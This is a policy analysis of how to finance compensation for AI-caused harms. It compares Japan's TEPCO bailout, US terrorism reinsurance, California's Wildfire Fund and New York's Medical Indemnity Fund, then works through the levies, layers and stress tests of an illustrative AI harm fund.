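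The projected repayment date has also moved back. In the board's worst case, the government would not recover its money until fiscal 2064. Four years earlier, the board had estimated fiscal 2051. One reason for the delay is that TEPCO's required payments had fallen from ¥70 billion to ¥40 billion a year, The Independent reported.

Even full repayment by 2064 would leave taxpayers with a loss, because TEPCO and the other utilities don't pay the interest. If the ¥8 trillion were repaid in 42 equal yearly payments and the government borrowed at 2 percent, those payments would be worth about ¥5.4 trillion at the start, so about a third of the loan would be a subsidy.

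The share sale looks even less certain. For the sale to produce a ¥4 trillion gain, TEPCO would have to be worth ¥7.5 trillion. The NDF estimates that this would take profits of about ¥450 billion a year, but TEPCO projects no more than ¥300 billion in any year to March 2035. NDF and TEPCO concede that they can't yet see a way to raise the ¥4 trillion.

TEPCO also has to pay to dismantle the wrecked reactors, which leaves less money for repayment. It lost ¥454 billion in the year to March 2026 after charges of more than ¥900 billion for this work, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss* (2026). It has spent more cash than it earned every year since fiscal 2018, and restarting two reactors at another plant would not fix its finances.

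Japan's scheme is a long-term public loan that includes a large subsidy. It has done its most important job by getting about ¥8 trillion to evacuees and other victims, who would otherwise have had to claim alongside the other creditors of a bankrupt utility. The law gave victims an unlimited claim against the utility, but paying them depended on the state's ability to borrow.

An AI fund could borrow this way only if its levy was sure to still bring in money decades later. Japanese households can't easily stop buying electricity from the grid, but AI customers could switch to untaxed models or foreign providers, so a 42-year loan to an AI fund would be much riskier for taxpayers.

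### How the US terrorism program divides a loss

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which Congress last revised in 2019, commits the US Treasury in advance to sharing insurers' losses from terrorism. The Treasury shares these losses only after its secretary certifies the attack as an act of terrorism and insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million.

Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the lines of insurance the program covers. The Treasury pays 80 percent of losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20 percent. Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of such premiums owes $700 million after an attack. It pays the first $200 million and 20 percent of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million, and the Treasury pays $400 million.

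The Treasury charges nothing for this promise in advance, but it must recover at least some of its money afterward through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. If an attack cost insurers $10 billion and the Treasury paid $4 billion of it, the Treasury would have to collect $5.6 billion, or 140 percent of its payment. Once losses pass a threshold based on all insurers' deductibles, recovering the excess becomes optional. The program therefore works much like a loan unless the attack is enormous, in which case the Treasury shares the losses.

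Neither the Treasury nor insurers that have met their deductibles owe anything for insured losses above $100 billion in a year. Victims would have to accept reduced payments or ask Congress for more.

The program seems to have restored terrorism cover after insurers withdrew it in 2001. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, notes that private insurers were willing to cover nuclear accidents and terrorism only after governments agreed to absorb the worst losses. But the act also requires insurers to offer terrorism cover, so it's unclear how much the federal money achieved by itself.

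It is harder to establish whether the program has made anyone careless, because large attacks are too rare for claims data to show how much riskier building owners' behavior has become. CSIS reports that Trout and colleagues describe the program as a subsidy in practice and cite evidence of moral hazard. Moral hazard is plausible because insurers get free protection against the largest losses and so have less reason to demand better security from the owners of tall buildings. The surcharge wouldn't correct this, because even businesses that no terrorist would target pay it.

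*How a Government Reinsurance Program Can Accelerate Maturation of the Cyber Insurance Market* (2025), by the national security think tank FDD, called on Congress to add a separate program for cyberattacks when it renewed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which was due to expire in 2027. Under FDD's proposal, the government would share losses above a threshold, up to a cap, and recover its payments from the insurance industry. FDD expects the program to cost taxpayers almost nothing.

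That is optimistic. Cyber insurers collect a little over $14 billion a year in premiums worldwide. To recover $20 billion over ten years, the government would need a surcharge of about 14 percent on all of those policies, and more if only American customers paid. FDD reports that some companies dropped their cover when premiums rose. If more companies did so to avoid the surcharge, the government would have to raise it for the rest or recover less.

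### Trout's compulsory state indemnity

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers be required to buy an indemnity from the government each time they train a model above a certain size. Size is measured in effective compute, which is the number of calculations used in training multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the developer's methods. The fee would depend on effective compute and the risk of disaster.

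A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts would estimate its probability in a yearly survey. For the $50 billion model failure in the earlier example, with a chance between one in 1,000 and one in 100, the fee would be between $50 million and $500 million. Developers would take part in the survey because of their inside knowledge, but they would have an obvious reason to lie.

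To encourage honesty, Trout would pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the other experts will answer. The score has two parts:

**score = ln(actual share giving your answer / average predicted share) + a reward for predicting the others well**

The rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people expected. Suppose 40 percent of experts answer "one in 100", but the average prediction (a geometric mean) was that 25 percent would. Everyone who gave that answer earns ln(40/25), or 0.47. The other 60 percent answered "one in 1,000", compared with an average prediction of 75 percent, so they each earn ln(60/75), or −0.22.

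This favors honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An expert who has seen signs of danger expects that some colleagues have seen them too, and that experts who haven't will underestimate how many share the worry. So the expert's true opinion is the answer most likely to be surprisingly common. The rule is attractive for events that may never have happened before because it doesn't require checking the answers against an actual disaster.

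The rule's main weakness is that it rewards experts for answering honestly but can't test whether they are right. If they have all overlooked the same danger, they can answer honestly, collect their rewards and still set a fee that is far too low.

Respondents also benefit from honesty only if they expect most others to be honest and have nothing else to gain by lying. If the fee depended on the mean of 100 answers, a developer that reported a risk of one in 1,000 instead of one in 100 would cut its fee for the $50 billion disaster by $4.5 million. The reward for an honest answer would have to exceed that amount. Alternatively, the government could follow Trout's other suggestion and leave out a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. The developer would then gain nothing directly by lying, but it might exaggerate the risk to raise its competitors' fees.

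Developers could still agree among themselves to understate the risk. Trout would fine them for collusion, reward whistleblowers and ensure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers. Enough independent experts could be hard to find, because many of the best-informed people work for the companies or depend on their funding. Trout also acknowledges that the rule needs more testing, although the available studies fit the theory.

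The fee might not reward safety as precisely as Trout intends. Trout criticizes nuclear indemnity fees because they depended only on a reactor's power, so operators couldn't lower them by running a plant more carefully. In one of the sample survey questions, experts estimate the chance of disaster from a model trained with a given amount of compute. If that were the only question, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same fee for models trained with the same amount of compute. To avoid this, experts would have to judge each developer's safeguards separately, and many would know too little to do so.

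Trout would spend the fees on safety research, matching developers' contributions by a formula that favors projects with many backers. If five developers each gave a project $1 million, it would receive $25 million in total, but a project with one $5 million backer would get no extra money. This could prevent disasters, but it leaves no reserve for victims. If a disaster happened anyway, the government would have to borrow all the money to compensate them.

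### The case for a staged backstop

CSIS prefers a structure like Price-Anderson's, in which the federal government covers losses beyond what the industry's money can pay. In its version, private companies would bear roughly the first $500 million of a loss, and an industry-financed pool would cover the next layer, up to the low tens of billions of dollars. If the pool's layer ended at $20 billion, taxpayers would owe the remaining $30 billion after a $50 billion disaster.

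Insurers would struggle to provide even the private layer. CSIS reports that OpenAI can buy only about $300 million of cover, and that specialist AI policies for other businesses cover at most $25 million to $50 million.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but introduce it in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents, and state regulators would map which losses insurers now exclude. Congress could then decide whether the backstop was needed and, if so, what it should cover. If Congress waits, a disaster might come first and lead to another unplanned rescue. But a backstop based on today's data would almost certainly be the wrong size and wrongly priced.

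The law would also have to specify what kind of model failure and how large a loss would trigger a payment, and which official would certify it. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses, and settled only in January 2024. A vague definition could delay payments to victims of an AI disaster for just as long.

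Some experts think the market will develop without this help. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that fears that AI risks can't be insured are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market is likely to grow, as it did for cyber risks. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay and would cost nothing. But it could still have costs if companies take more risks because it exists, or if insurers stop developing products that the government offers for free.

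### Whether insurers would make a guarantee safer

A backstop above private insurance is supposed to keep companies careful, because insurers lose money first and so will demand safeguards. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt this, citing cyber insurance, where insurers have had more than twenty years to try this approach.

Cyber insurers lacked data because companies didn't have to report most attacks, and old data became less useful when attackers changed their methods. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and led them to double or triple many customers' premiums. Insurers also had trouble judging customers' security. Most relied on questionnaires and set premiums mainly by revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security often got no discount. Insurers that wanted to inspect customers'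 security more closely risked losing them to less demanding competitors.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI, and less agreement about which safeguards work. They make an exception for risks like self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to study.

Cyber insurers' record is somewhat better than this suggests. FDD finds that their requirements are beginning to improve security measurably, although it agrees that they rarely hold customers to their promises. A few frontier AI developers would also be easier to inspect than thousands of ordinary businesses. Still, experience with cyber insurance is a good reason for a government not to rely on insurers alone to limit the risk it takes on.

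Schwarcz and Wolff would rather require companies to report risks and incidents, as a 2025 California law does for large AI developers. The law limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Reporting would help a compensation fund set its levy, but it wouldn't pay claims. Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators, too, struggle to identify the right safeguards.

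### Does a written promise invite more risk?

Trout argues that the government is already the insurer of last resort, because it can't credibly refuse to help disaster victims or rescue a critical industry. On this view, a formal program only lets the government charge for a risk it bears anyway. Fukushima supports the argument, because Japan had promised in advance to pay only a small part of the loss but ended up financing almost all of it.

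On the other hand, companies and their lenders may rely more on a written guarantee than on a vague hope of rescue. How much more depends on how confident they already are of a rescue. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance per year of causing $30 billion of damage that it can't pay for. If everyone thinks a rescue is 80 percent likely, the developer already receives a hidden subsidy worth $240 million a year, and a free written guarantee would raise it to $300 million. If everyone thinks a rescue is only 20 percent likely, the same guarantee would raise the subsidy from $60 million to $300 million.

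A fee of $300 million a year would remove the subsidy in both cases. The case for a written promise is therefore strong if the government charges roughly the right fee, and weak if it charges nothing, as the terrorism program does. For AI, the fee is the hardest part to get right because estimates of the risk could be wrong by a factor of ten. Companies would also lobby every year for a lower fee, while the taxpayers who benefit from a higher one would hardly notice it.

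Legislators can limit the damage from a mispriced guarantee by guaranteeing payment only to victims, not to the company. The state would pay approved claims at once and then recover whatever it could from the developer, even if that bankrupted the company. Shareholders and lenders could still lose their entire investment. Japan instead kept TEPCO in business, partly because it needed the company to supply electricity and dismantle the reactors. A government might likewise depend on an AI developer whose models ran hospitals and banks, so the law should provide for someone else to keep those systems running if the developer failed.

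### Harms that no payment could repair

Even under a generous guarantee, compensation can replace a house or an income but can't bring back the dead or reopen the land around Fukushima that is still closed to its former residents. It does help people live with such losses.

A disaster could also exceed what any government can pay. Trout notes that governments, like companies, could not pay for an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently destroys civilization. There might be no claimants, courts or currency left. A promise to pay afterward is worthless, so any payment has to come beforehand, and its only use is to make the event less likely.

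The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts make developers pay extra damages when they cause a smaller harm that suggests they were running an uninsurable risk. Trout, who would instead charge for the risk directly through a fee, objects that judges and juries would have to guess how closely that harm and the larger risk were related, and that companies might spend more on lawyers than on safety.

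A fee for extinction risk would depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody can check. At $6 million per death, the value Wheatley and colleagues used for nuclear accidents, losing 8 billion lives would amount to $48 quadrillion in damages. If a training run had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, the fee would be $48 billion, enough to stop almost any project. At one in a billion, it would be $48 million, which a large developer could easily afford. A government that believed the one-in-a-million estimate would have more reason to forbid the training run than to insure it.

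## Checking solvency and refilling the fund

Even for disasters a fund can pay for, its managers need to foresee a shortage early enough to raise the levy, borrow or buy more cover.

### Valuations, reserves, stress tests and triggers

An actuarial valuation compares what a fund owns and expects to collect with what it expects to pay, all in today's money. For the battery fund, this comparison showed a gap of $130 million when the fund had $110 million in the bank.

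The hardest item to estimate is usually the reserve for harm that has happened but nobody has claimed for yet, which insurers call "incurred but not reported". Suppose 40 percent of battery fire claimants apply in the year of their injury, 30 percent a year later, and the remaining 30 percent a year after that. If 400 people injured this year have applied, the actuary expects 600 more applications from this year's injuries and another 300 from last year's. Each application costs the fund $40,000 on average, counting refusals as zero, so the reserve for these 900 applications is $36 million.

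This method fails if people start applying later than they used to. If only 25 percent now apply in the first year, 400 applications mean 1,200 more are still to come, and the reserve for this year's injuries should be $48 million instead of $24 million. The asbestos forecasters faced a harder version of this problem because claimants took decades to fall ill.

In a stress test, managers check whether the fund could still pay claims after a particular disaster, such as a faulty batch of batteries that injures 20,000 people while battery sales fall by half. They can also work backward to find the smallest disaster that would exhaust the fund.

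An automatic trigger is a rule that raises the levy, makes a loan available or stops new claims when a chosen measure crosses a threshold. Such a rule makes it harder for managers and legislators to put off an unpopular decision.

### The California Wildfire Fund

California created its Wildfire Fund in July 2019, six months after PG&E filed for bankruptcy. When a utility's equipment starts a fire, the utility pays the victims, and the fund reimburses it for claims above $1 billion a year. According to the draft bill *Wildfire liability fund* (2025), the fund was meant to stabilize utilities, protect their customers and compensate victims quickly.

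*CA Catastrophe Response Council Meeting Materials August 6 2026* (2026) put the fund's original capacity at about $21 billion. Shareholders of PG&E, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric paid $7.5 billion at the start and add $300 million a year. About 11.5 million customers pay a surcharge averaging $78 a year, which raises about $900 million annually until 2036. A $2 billion state loan, repaid by April 2023, provided early cash. By the end of June 2026 the fund had collected $14.7 billion and paid out $1.13 billion, all for two fires that PG&E's equipment started.

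The California Wildfire Fund's *2025 CWF Annual Report* (2025) defines the fund's durability as the likelihood that it can pay eligible claims each year over a number of years. The California Earthquake Authority, which runs the fund, bases its forecasts on computer models of catastrophe losses. The utilities made their own estimates for their accounts. Edison and PG&E assumed that the fund would last 20 years, and San Diego Gas & Electric assumed 25.

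### How one fire overturned the forecast

The Eaton Fire began near Altadena on 7 January 2025, less than six years after the fund opened. It killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 structures. Fire officials concluded in 2026 that Edison's equipment had started the fire, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Equipment Blamed for Deadly Eaton Fire in Los Angeles* (2026). PG&E's two fires will use about 6 percent of the fund's $21 billion, but the Earthquake Authority warned that the Eaton Fire could use up the rest.

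The final cost is still unknown. Estimates of insured losses from this fire alone range from $7 billion (Moody's low estimate) to $22.8 billion (the high estimate from an actuary at Milliman). Edison has settled with two insurers for an average of 55 cents on the dollar. It has also offered $743 million to about 5,200 people and businesses through a voluntary program, an average of roughly $143,000 each. About 12,000 had applied by June. *Lack of wildfire reform is having ‘dire and escalating impacts’* (DiGangi, 2026) reports 38,000 plaintiffs in lawsuits, up from about 30,000 in the spring.

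These figures allow a rough stress test. After paying PG&E's claims, the fund runs out of money if Eaton settlements exceed about $20.7 billion, including the first $1 billion, which Edison pays. The table assumes that all insurers settle for 55 cents on the dollar and that there are 50,000 other claimants.

| Insured losses | Total if other claimants average $143,000 | Total if they average twice that |
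|---|---|---|
| $7 billion | $11 billion | $18 billion |
| $15.2 billion | $16 billion | $23 billion |
| $22.8 billion | $20 billion | $27 billion |

The fund stays solvent in four of the six cases. But the table leaves out claims by public bodies, and people who accept early offers may have smaller losses than those who sue. The first jury trial is due in January 2027, and a few large verdicts could make every later settlement more expensive.

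The fund's balance sheet shows almost none of this danger. Its assets grew from $13.5 billion to $15.1 billion in the year to June 2026, while its reserves for claims fell from $590 million to $441 million. The reserve for the Eaton Fire is only $295 million, which matches the amount Edison has recorded as recoverable from the fund. Edison had recorded losses of $1.3 billion by March, and said it expected more but couldn't yet estimate a range.

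The fire doesn't prove the forecasters were careless. If a ruinous fire has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, about one fund in nine will face one within six years. The utilities' mistake was to treat an uncertain forecast as the fund's actual lifespan. In March 2026 Edison and PG&E were still using a 20-year lifespan in their accounts, and Edison said it had no new information that would let it change the figure.

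### New money that arrives after 2029

According to California Catastrophe Response Council (2025), legislators passed SB 254 before it was clear that the Eaton Fire would draw on the fund at all. The law, signed on 19 September 2025, closed the original account to new fires and created a separate account of up to $18 billion for later ones. Future victims will not have to share money with victims of the Eaton Fire, but the new account is still empty.

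| Source | Amount | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' surcharge | $9 billion | 2036 to 2045 |
| Shareholders' yearly payments | $5.1 billion | 2029 to 2045 |
| Shareholders' extra payment | $3.9 billion | Only if claims require it |

At 4 percent interest, the $14.1 billion of scheduled payments is worth about $8.5 billion at the end of 2026. If a fire in 2027 cost the fund $10 billion, the state would have to borrow most of the money. The law allows up to $9 billion of bonds backed by the surcharge. The Earthquake Authority also wants the law to make clear that shareholders' future payments can back bonds.

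The Earthquake Authority can start the payments when it projects that the fund would otherwise be within three years of running out, or when a utility expects claims from a new fire. In August 2026 it told the council that it planned to rely on the projection. Waiting for a fire would mean arranging the surcharge and the bonds just when investors were most worried about the fund. The Earthquake Authority decides whether to start the payments, so the trigger is not fully automatic. This power lapses at the end of 2028.

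The August report concludes that the fund has more than three years left, mainly because of the new account. It also says that nobody can determine the fund's overall durability while that account is inactive. The three-year conclusion depends partly on how slowly claims are paid. In 2026, PG&E was still settling claims from its October 2019 fire. The original account could therefore owe more than it will ever have and still hold plenty of cash in 2029.

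A larger refill would be expensive. The California Earthquake Authority's *Enhancing California's Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* estimates that a fund would need $36 billion, twice what the 2025 law promises, to have a 75 percent chance of lasting 20 years.

California's legislature did not settle the matter in 2026. Lawmakers rejected Governor Gavin Newsom's proposal to limit utilities' liability (Austin, *California Legislature to vote on wildfire reforms after blocking key parts*, 2026). A wildfire liability bill that Newsom and the utilities opposed then failed without an Assembly vote (CalMatters, *Wildfire liability bill dies without a vote on final day of session*, 2026). Edison's chief executive has warned that delay into 2027 will be costly, though Edison has an interest in limiting what it owes.

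### What a utility has to repay

After a fire, California's utilities regulator decides whether the utility acted prudently. The utility has to repay the fund only if it acted imprudently, and the 2019 law normally limits repayments over three years to 20 percent of the equity that shareholders have invested in the utility's power lines and related equipment. The limit doesn't apply if the utility willfully disregarded safety or had no valid safety certificate when the fire started.

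Suppose the limit is $4 billion, and a worn power line has a 1 percent chance per year of starting a $20 billion fire. Replacing the line would prevent an average of $200 million of harm a year. But the utility would pay at most $5 billion for the fire, the first $1 billion of claims plus the $4 billion limit, so replacing the line saves it an average of only $50 million a year. If it expects the regulator to excuse it from the $4 billion half the time, the saving falls to $30 million.

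The limit can also make a utility less careful about what it pays claimants, since the fund pays anything above the limit. The Earthquake Authority therefore reimburses only settlements that show "reasonable business judgment", a rule that can catch overpayments but doesn't prevent fires. Its reviewers have examined almost a quarter of the eligible claims from PG&E's 2021 Dixie Fire, which account for about 60 percent of the total value of those claims.

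A limit makes sense because a bankrupt utility can't pay victims or repair its lines. Regulators can also order repairs that shareholders wouldn't choose to make, and customers normally pay for approved safety work. The 2025 law changed this arrangement slightly. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California enacts new electric transmission financing programs* (2025), utilities can't add the first $6 billion of their fire-prevention investment to the equity on which shareholders earn a return. This saves customers money but gives utilities one less reason to invest.

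### New York's Medical Indemnity Fund

New York's Medical Indemnity Fund, created in 2011, pays the future medical costs of children who suffered neurological injuries at birth and won a settlement or court award. *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2999-I* requires the fund to stop enrolling children when its estimated liabilities reach 80 percent of its assets.

On 2 May 2024 the state health department announced on its website that the fund had stopped accepting new children. The *Albany Report* (2024) from MLMIC, a malpractice insurer, called the announcement sudden. Children already in the fund kept their benefits. The law allows enrollment to resume only after a new deposit brings liabilities back below the threshold, and the fund must then admit children in the order they applied.

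Suppose such a fund has $1 billion and each child's care will cost $2 million. Enrolling the 400th child brings liabilities to $800 million and closes the fund to new enrollees. The 401st child may have the same injury but gets nothing from the fund until the state adds money, and the family probably has to seek the cost of care from the hospital or its insurer.

The rule protects enrolled children from payment cuts and exposes the shortage while the fund still has money to spare. But it would be fairer to raise the fund's income at 60 percent, arrange a loan at 70 percent and close enrollment only if both measures failed. The New York State Legislature's bill *NY A10301* would have required quarterly calculations, published within 30 days, and 60 days' notice before a suspension. More frequent calculations would give the state time to act. Advance notice is fairer to families who are close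 to a settlement, but it could start a rush like the one at the September 11th fund and make the fund close sooner.

A percentage threshold works best when liabilities grow gradually, as they do when a fund enrolls one child at a time. But one fire raised expected claims on California's fund from about 6 percent of its capacity to possibly more than 100 percent. A fund that faces both kinds of risk needs a threshold for slow growth and money arranged in advance for a sudden disaster.

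### When an AI fund should recalculate

An AI fund should have a full valuation every year and another whenever something important changes. The thresholds below are suggestions because there is no claims record to derive them from.

| Event | What the actuary should recalculate |
|---|---|
| A new model completes tasks twice as long as the best model could at the last valuation | Disaster scenarios and the cap |
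| AI systems gain a new power, such as making payments | The average award |
| Usage grows by half within three months | The number of claims |
| One model's share of usage passes 40 percent | Losses from a shared defect |
| A developer publishes the weights of a leading model | Claims from users who pay no levy |
| Insurers exclude a common AI harm | Recoveries from responsible companies |

Giving a product a new ability can raise losses even if usage doesn't change. Suppose an assistant that recommends products makes 1,000 errors a year, at $200 each. Its developer then lets it pay bills. The number of users and the error rate stay the same, but each error now costs $5,000, so yearly losses rise from $200,000 to $5 million.

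If the length of tasks AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, the first rule would require about three extra valuations a year. That is manageable if the actuary updates only the affected estimates. Outside testers should measure the models' abilities, because developers would have a reason to understate them if higher scores raised the levy. The law should set a deadline of perhaps 60 days for each valuation, so that the levy formula uses current estimates.

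### Warning signs and responses

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Unreported claims are rising | Increase the reserve, raise the next levy and hold back part of each award if money may run short |
| The levy base is falling | Raise the rate by formula while companies can still pay, and take security from companies that may leave or fail |
| One event may take more than a quarter of the assets | Order a valuation within 30 days, base first payments on the high estimate, arrange a loan and set up a separate account for later events |
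| Delays are lengthening | Hire more claims officers, publish waiting times and count every waiting claim as money owed |
| A few payments supply most of the income, as with criminal fines | Plan spending around a poor year and save the excess |

Managers can easily miss growing payment delays because the delays increase the fund's balance. If the battery fund's average wait rose from six months to eighteen, the fund would eventually hold an extra $40 million, a full year's awards, all of it owed to people who had already applied.

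## A worked design for an AI harm fund

A designer can combine the levy, the layers, the cap and the state's promise in one illustrative fund and then test what would make it fail. Every input below is an assumption, because no data yet establish how many AI harms would qualify, how much they would cost or how heavy the tail of losses is. The results therefore show how the parts of a fund interact but can't predict a real fund's bill. Trout and colleagues think insurers can get much of the missing cost data from similar incidents that don't involve AI. For example, a designer could replace the average award used here with the average payment for a doctor's wrong advice.

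The fund keeps two accounts. A routine account pays unrelated everyday claims, and a catastrophe account pays when a single cause does more than $10 million of damage. The accounts are separate so that a disaster can't use up the money set aside for everyday claims.

### The routine account and a shared defect

The routine account pays 2,000 claims a year of $250,000 each, or $500 million. If the claims are independent, their yearly number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation is then √2,000, or about 45 claims, which cost $11 million. The yearly bill would be between $478 million and $522 million in 19 years out of 20. Awards would differ in size, but even if their standard deviation equaled their average, the standard deviation of the yearly bill would rise only to $16 million.

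Underestimating the average number of claims would cost far more than bad luck. If the true average were 3,000 a year, the account would owe an extra $250 million annually. Managers would probably notice within months, though, and the levy formula could correct for it.

A shared defect does its damage too quickly for that. Suppose one model handles 40 percent of all AI use, and a faulty update makes it cause ten times its usual number of injuries for three months. Its claims for that period rise from 200 to 2,000, and the extra 1,800 cost $450 million, about 40 times the account's usual standard deviation of $11 million. A 10 percent chance of such a defect each year adds only 9 percent to the account's average bill but raises the standard deviation to about $135 million.

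The fund therefore needs a rule for moving claims between accounts. Once claims with the same cause total more than $10 million, they all move to the catastrophe account. Claims officers then have to distinguish a defect in the model from a mistake by the company that built an app on it. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers with the same problem rerun the prompts on the underlying model without the app's software, and check the app's own instructions and data. This is too expensive for most single claims, but the fund could do it once for a whole cluster. The fund would also have to require companies to keep the logs.

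### What each layer costs

For the catastrophe account, we assume two events a year with losses above $10 million, and a Pareto tail for those losses. To get each payer's figure in the table, we apply the layer formula to that payer's band of loss and multiply by two, the number of events a year.

| Payer | Part of each event's cost | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.7 | Highest cost ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
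| Responsible developer | Up to $100 million | 47 | 66 | 86 | 2 |
| Fund | $100 million to $1 billion | 9 | 46 | 132 | 15 |
| Reinsurance and bonds | $1 to $3 billion | 1.7 | 22 | 104 | 61 |
| Retrospective premiums | $3 to $15 billion | 1.3 | 32 | 229 | 179 |
| State | $15 to $100 billion | 0.6 | 38 | 459 | about 720 |

*Expected yearly cost in $ millions*

All three versions of the tail assume two events a year above $10 million, but they diverge as losses grow. An event is (x/10)^0.8 times as likely to cost more than x million dollars if α is 0.7 as it is if α is 1.5, where 0.8 is the difference between the two indexes. That makes it about 6 times as likely to pass $100 million and 40 times as likely to pass $1 billion. The fund's layer covers losses between those amounts, so it costs about 15 times as much with the lower α. The state's layer costs some 700 times as much, because it lies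 between $15 billion, where the ratio is about 350, and $100 billion, where it is almost 1,600.

Mistakes about the number of events matter much less. With four events a year instead of two, every figure in the table would double.

The same spread appears in the chance that each payer ever has to pay:

| Chance of at least one event in ten years above | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
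| $1 billion, where reinsurers start paying | 2% | 18% | 55% |
| $3 billion, where retrospective premiums start | 0.4% | 6% | 31% |
| $15 billion, where the state starts | 0.03% | 1.3% | 11% |
| $100 billion, where claimants start losing money | 0.002% | 0.2% | 3% |

Ordinary insurance rules don't settle how much money the fund needs. Trout and colleagues note that regulators typically require an insurer to hold enough capital to cover a once-in-200-years loss. For this fund, that loss would be about $540 million if α is 1.5, $4 billion if α is 1, and $52 billion if α is 0.7. Depending on α, the fund's own layer could therefore be enough to meet the standard, or the state could have to provide tens of billions of dollars.

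If damages exceed $100 billion, the fund pays pro rata, so victims of a $200 billion disaster would get 50 cents on the dollar. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at over $10 trillion. After an AI-assisted biological attack on that scale, victims would get about one cent on the dollar. The fund should also count only direct harm toward the limit. Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown, and no levy on AI companies could cover that.

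### Turning the costs into a levy

The levy pays for the routine account, the fund's own layer, the reinsurance premium and a fee for the state's promise. Developers directly pay the first $100 million of losses from each event and any retrospective premiums.

Administration takes a fifth of the money raised for routine claims, as in the battery fund. Whatever the value of α, reinsurers and bond investors charge 8 percent of their $2 billion limit, the middle of the range that insurers quoted to Trout. The assumption is generous, since few sellers have offered anything close to $2 billion of cover for AI catastrophes.

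| Yearly cost in $ millions | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine awards | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Administration | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Fund's layer | 9 | 46 | 132 |
| Reinsurance premium | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| State's fee | 1 | 38 | 459 |
| **Total** | **795** | **869** | **1,376** |
| **Share of $131 billion of revenue** | **0.61%** | **0.66%** | **1.05%** |

The $131 billion is the combined yearly revenue of two leading developers. Anthropic's run rate, which projects recent sales over a whole year, was about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion at the end of November. Including Google, Meta and xAI would lower the rate.

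A levy of 1.1 percent would raise $1.44 billion, enough to cover the costs in even the most expensive column. This margin for uncertainty is affordable because routine claims make up much of the total cost. The levy rate therefore varies less than twofold, while the price of the state's layer varies 700-fold. Without knowing α, a legislature could set a tolerable levy but could not tell whether it was charging a fair price for the state's layer.

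At first, the state could accept the $38 million fee and let the catastrophe account keep the rest, which would add $618 million a year before claims. Once the account held $1.8 billion, enough to pay its full layer twice, the margin would go to the state. Until then, taxpayers would be underpaid if extreme losses were relatively likely, but a new fund needs a reserve more urgently than the Treasury needs the money.

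The law must define revenue carefully because AI companies record it differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that if a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Under Anthropic's method, OpenAI's annualized revenue in September would have been about $70 billion, and a 1.1 percent levy would have raised $220 million more a year. Charging the levy on what the final customer pays would remove this difference.

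Run rates can also badly mislead a fund about how much cash it will receive. Anthropic booked $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) puts its third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion. A levy on those nine months would have raised only 55 percent of what the October run rate implies over nine months. Growth makes this error harmless after a year or two, but growth may not last. Anthropic warns in its filing of a possible sharp slowdown, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI's run rate has hardly moved since September, after its sales grew 50 percent between the second and third quarters.

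These figures also include sales outside the country. If half of all sales were to foreign customers, a levy on domestic sales alone would have to be about 2.1 percent to cover the costs in the most expensive column.

Test results could move a developer's rate up or down. Trout and colleagues write that nuclear insurers have varied their premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' safety reports. A similar spread here would give rates from 0.9 to 1.25 percent of revenue. For a company with $81 billion of revenue, the difference would be $284 million a year, enough to fund a good deal of safety work.

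### Three tests of the fund

Suppose the fund has just opened and has not yet collected any levy. Five developers have paid $1 billion into the catastrophe account, and each can owe up to $2.4 billion in retrospective premiums.

| $ million | Two $1 billion events in a year | $15 billion event that bankrupts its developer | $3 billion event after reinsurers withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved claims | 2,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 |
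| Responsible developers pay | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Fund pays | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Reinsurers and bondholders pay | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Other developers pay | 0 | 9,600 | 0 |
| State pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Left unpaid** | **800** | **2,500** | **2,000** |

The state has promised up to $85 billion per event, but it pays nothing in these three cases because each shortfall arises below the point where state coverage starts.

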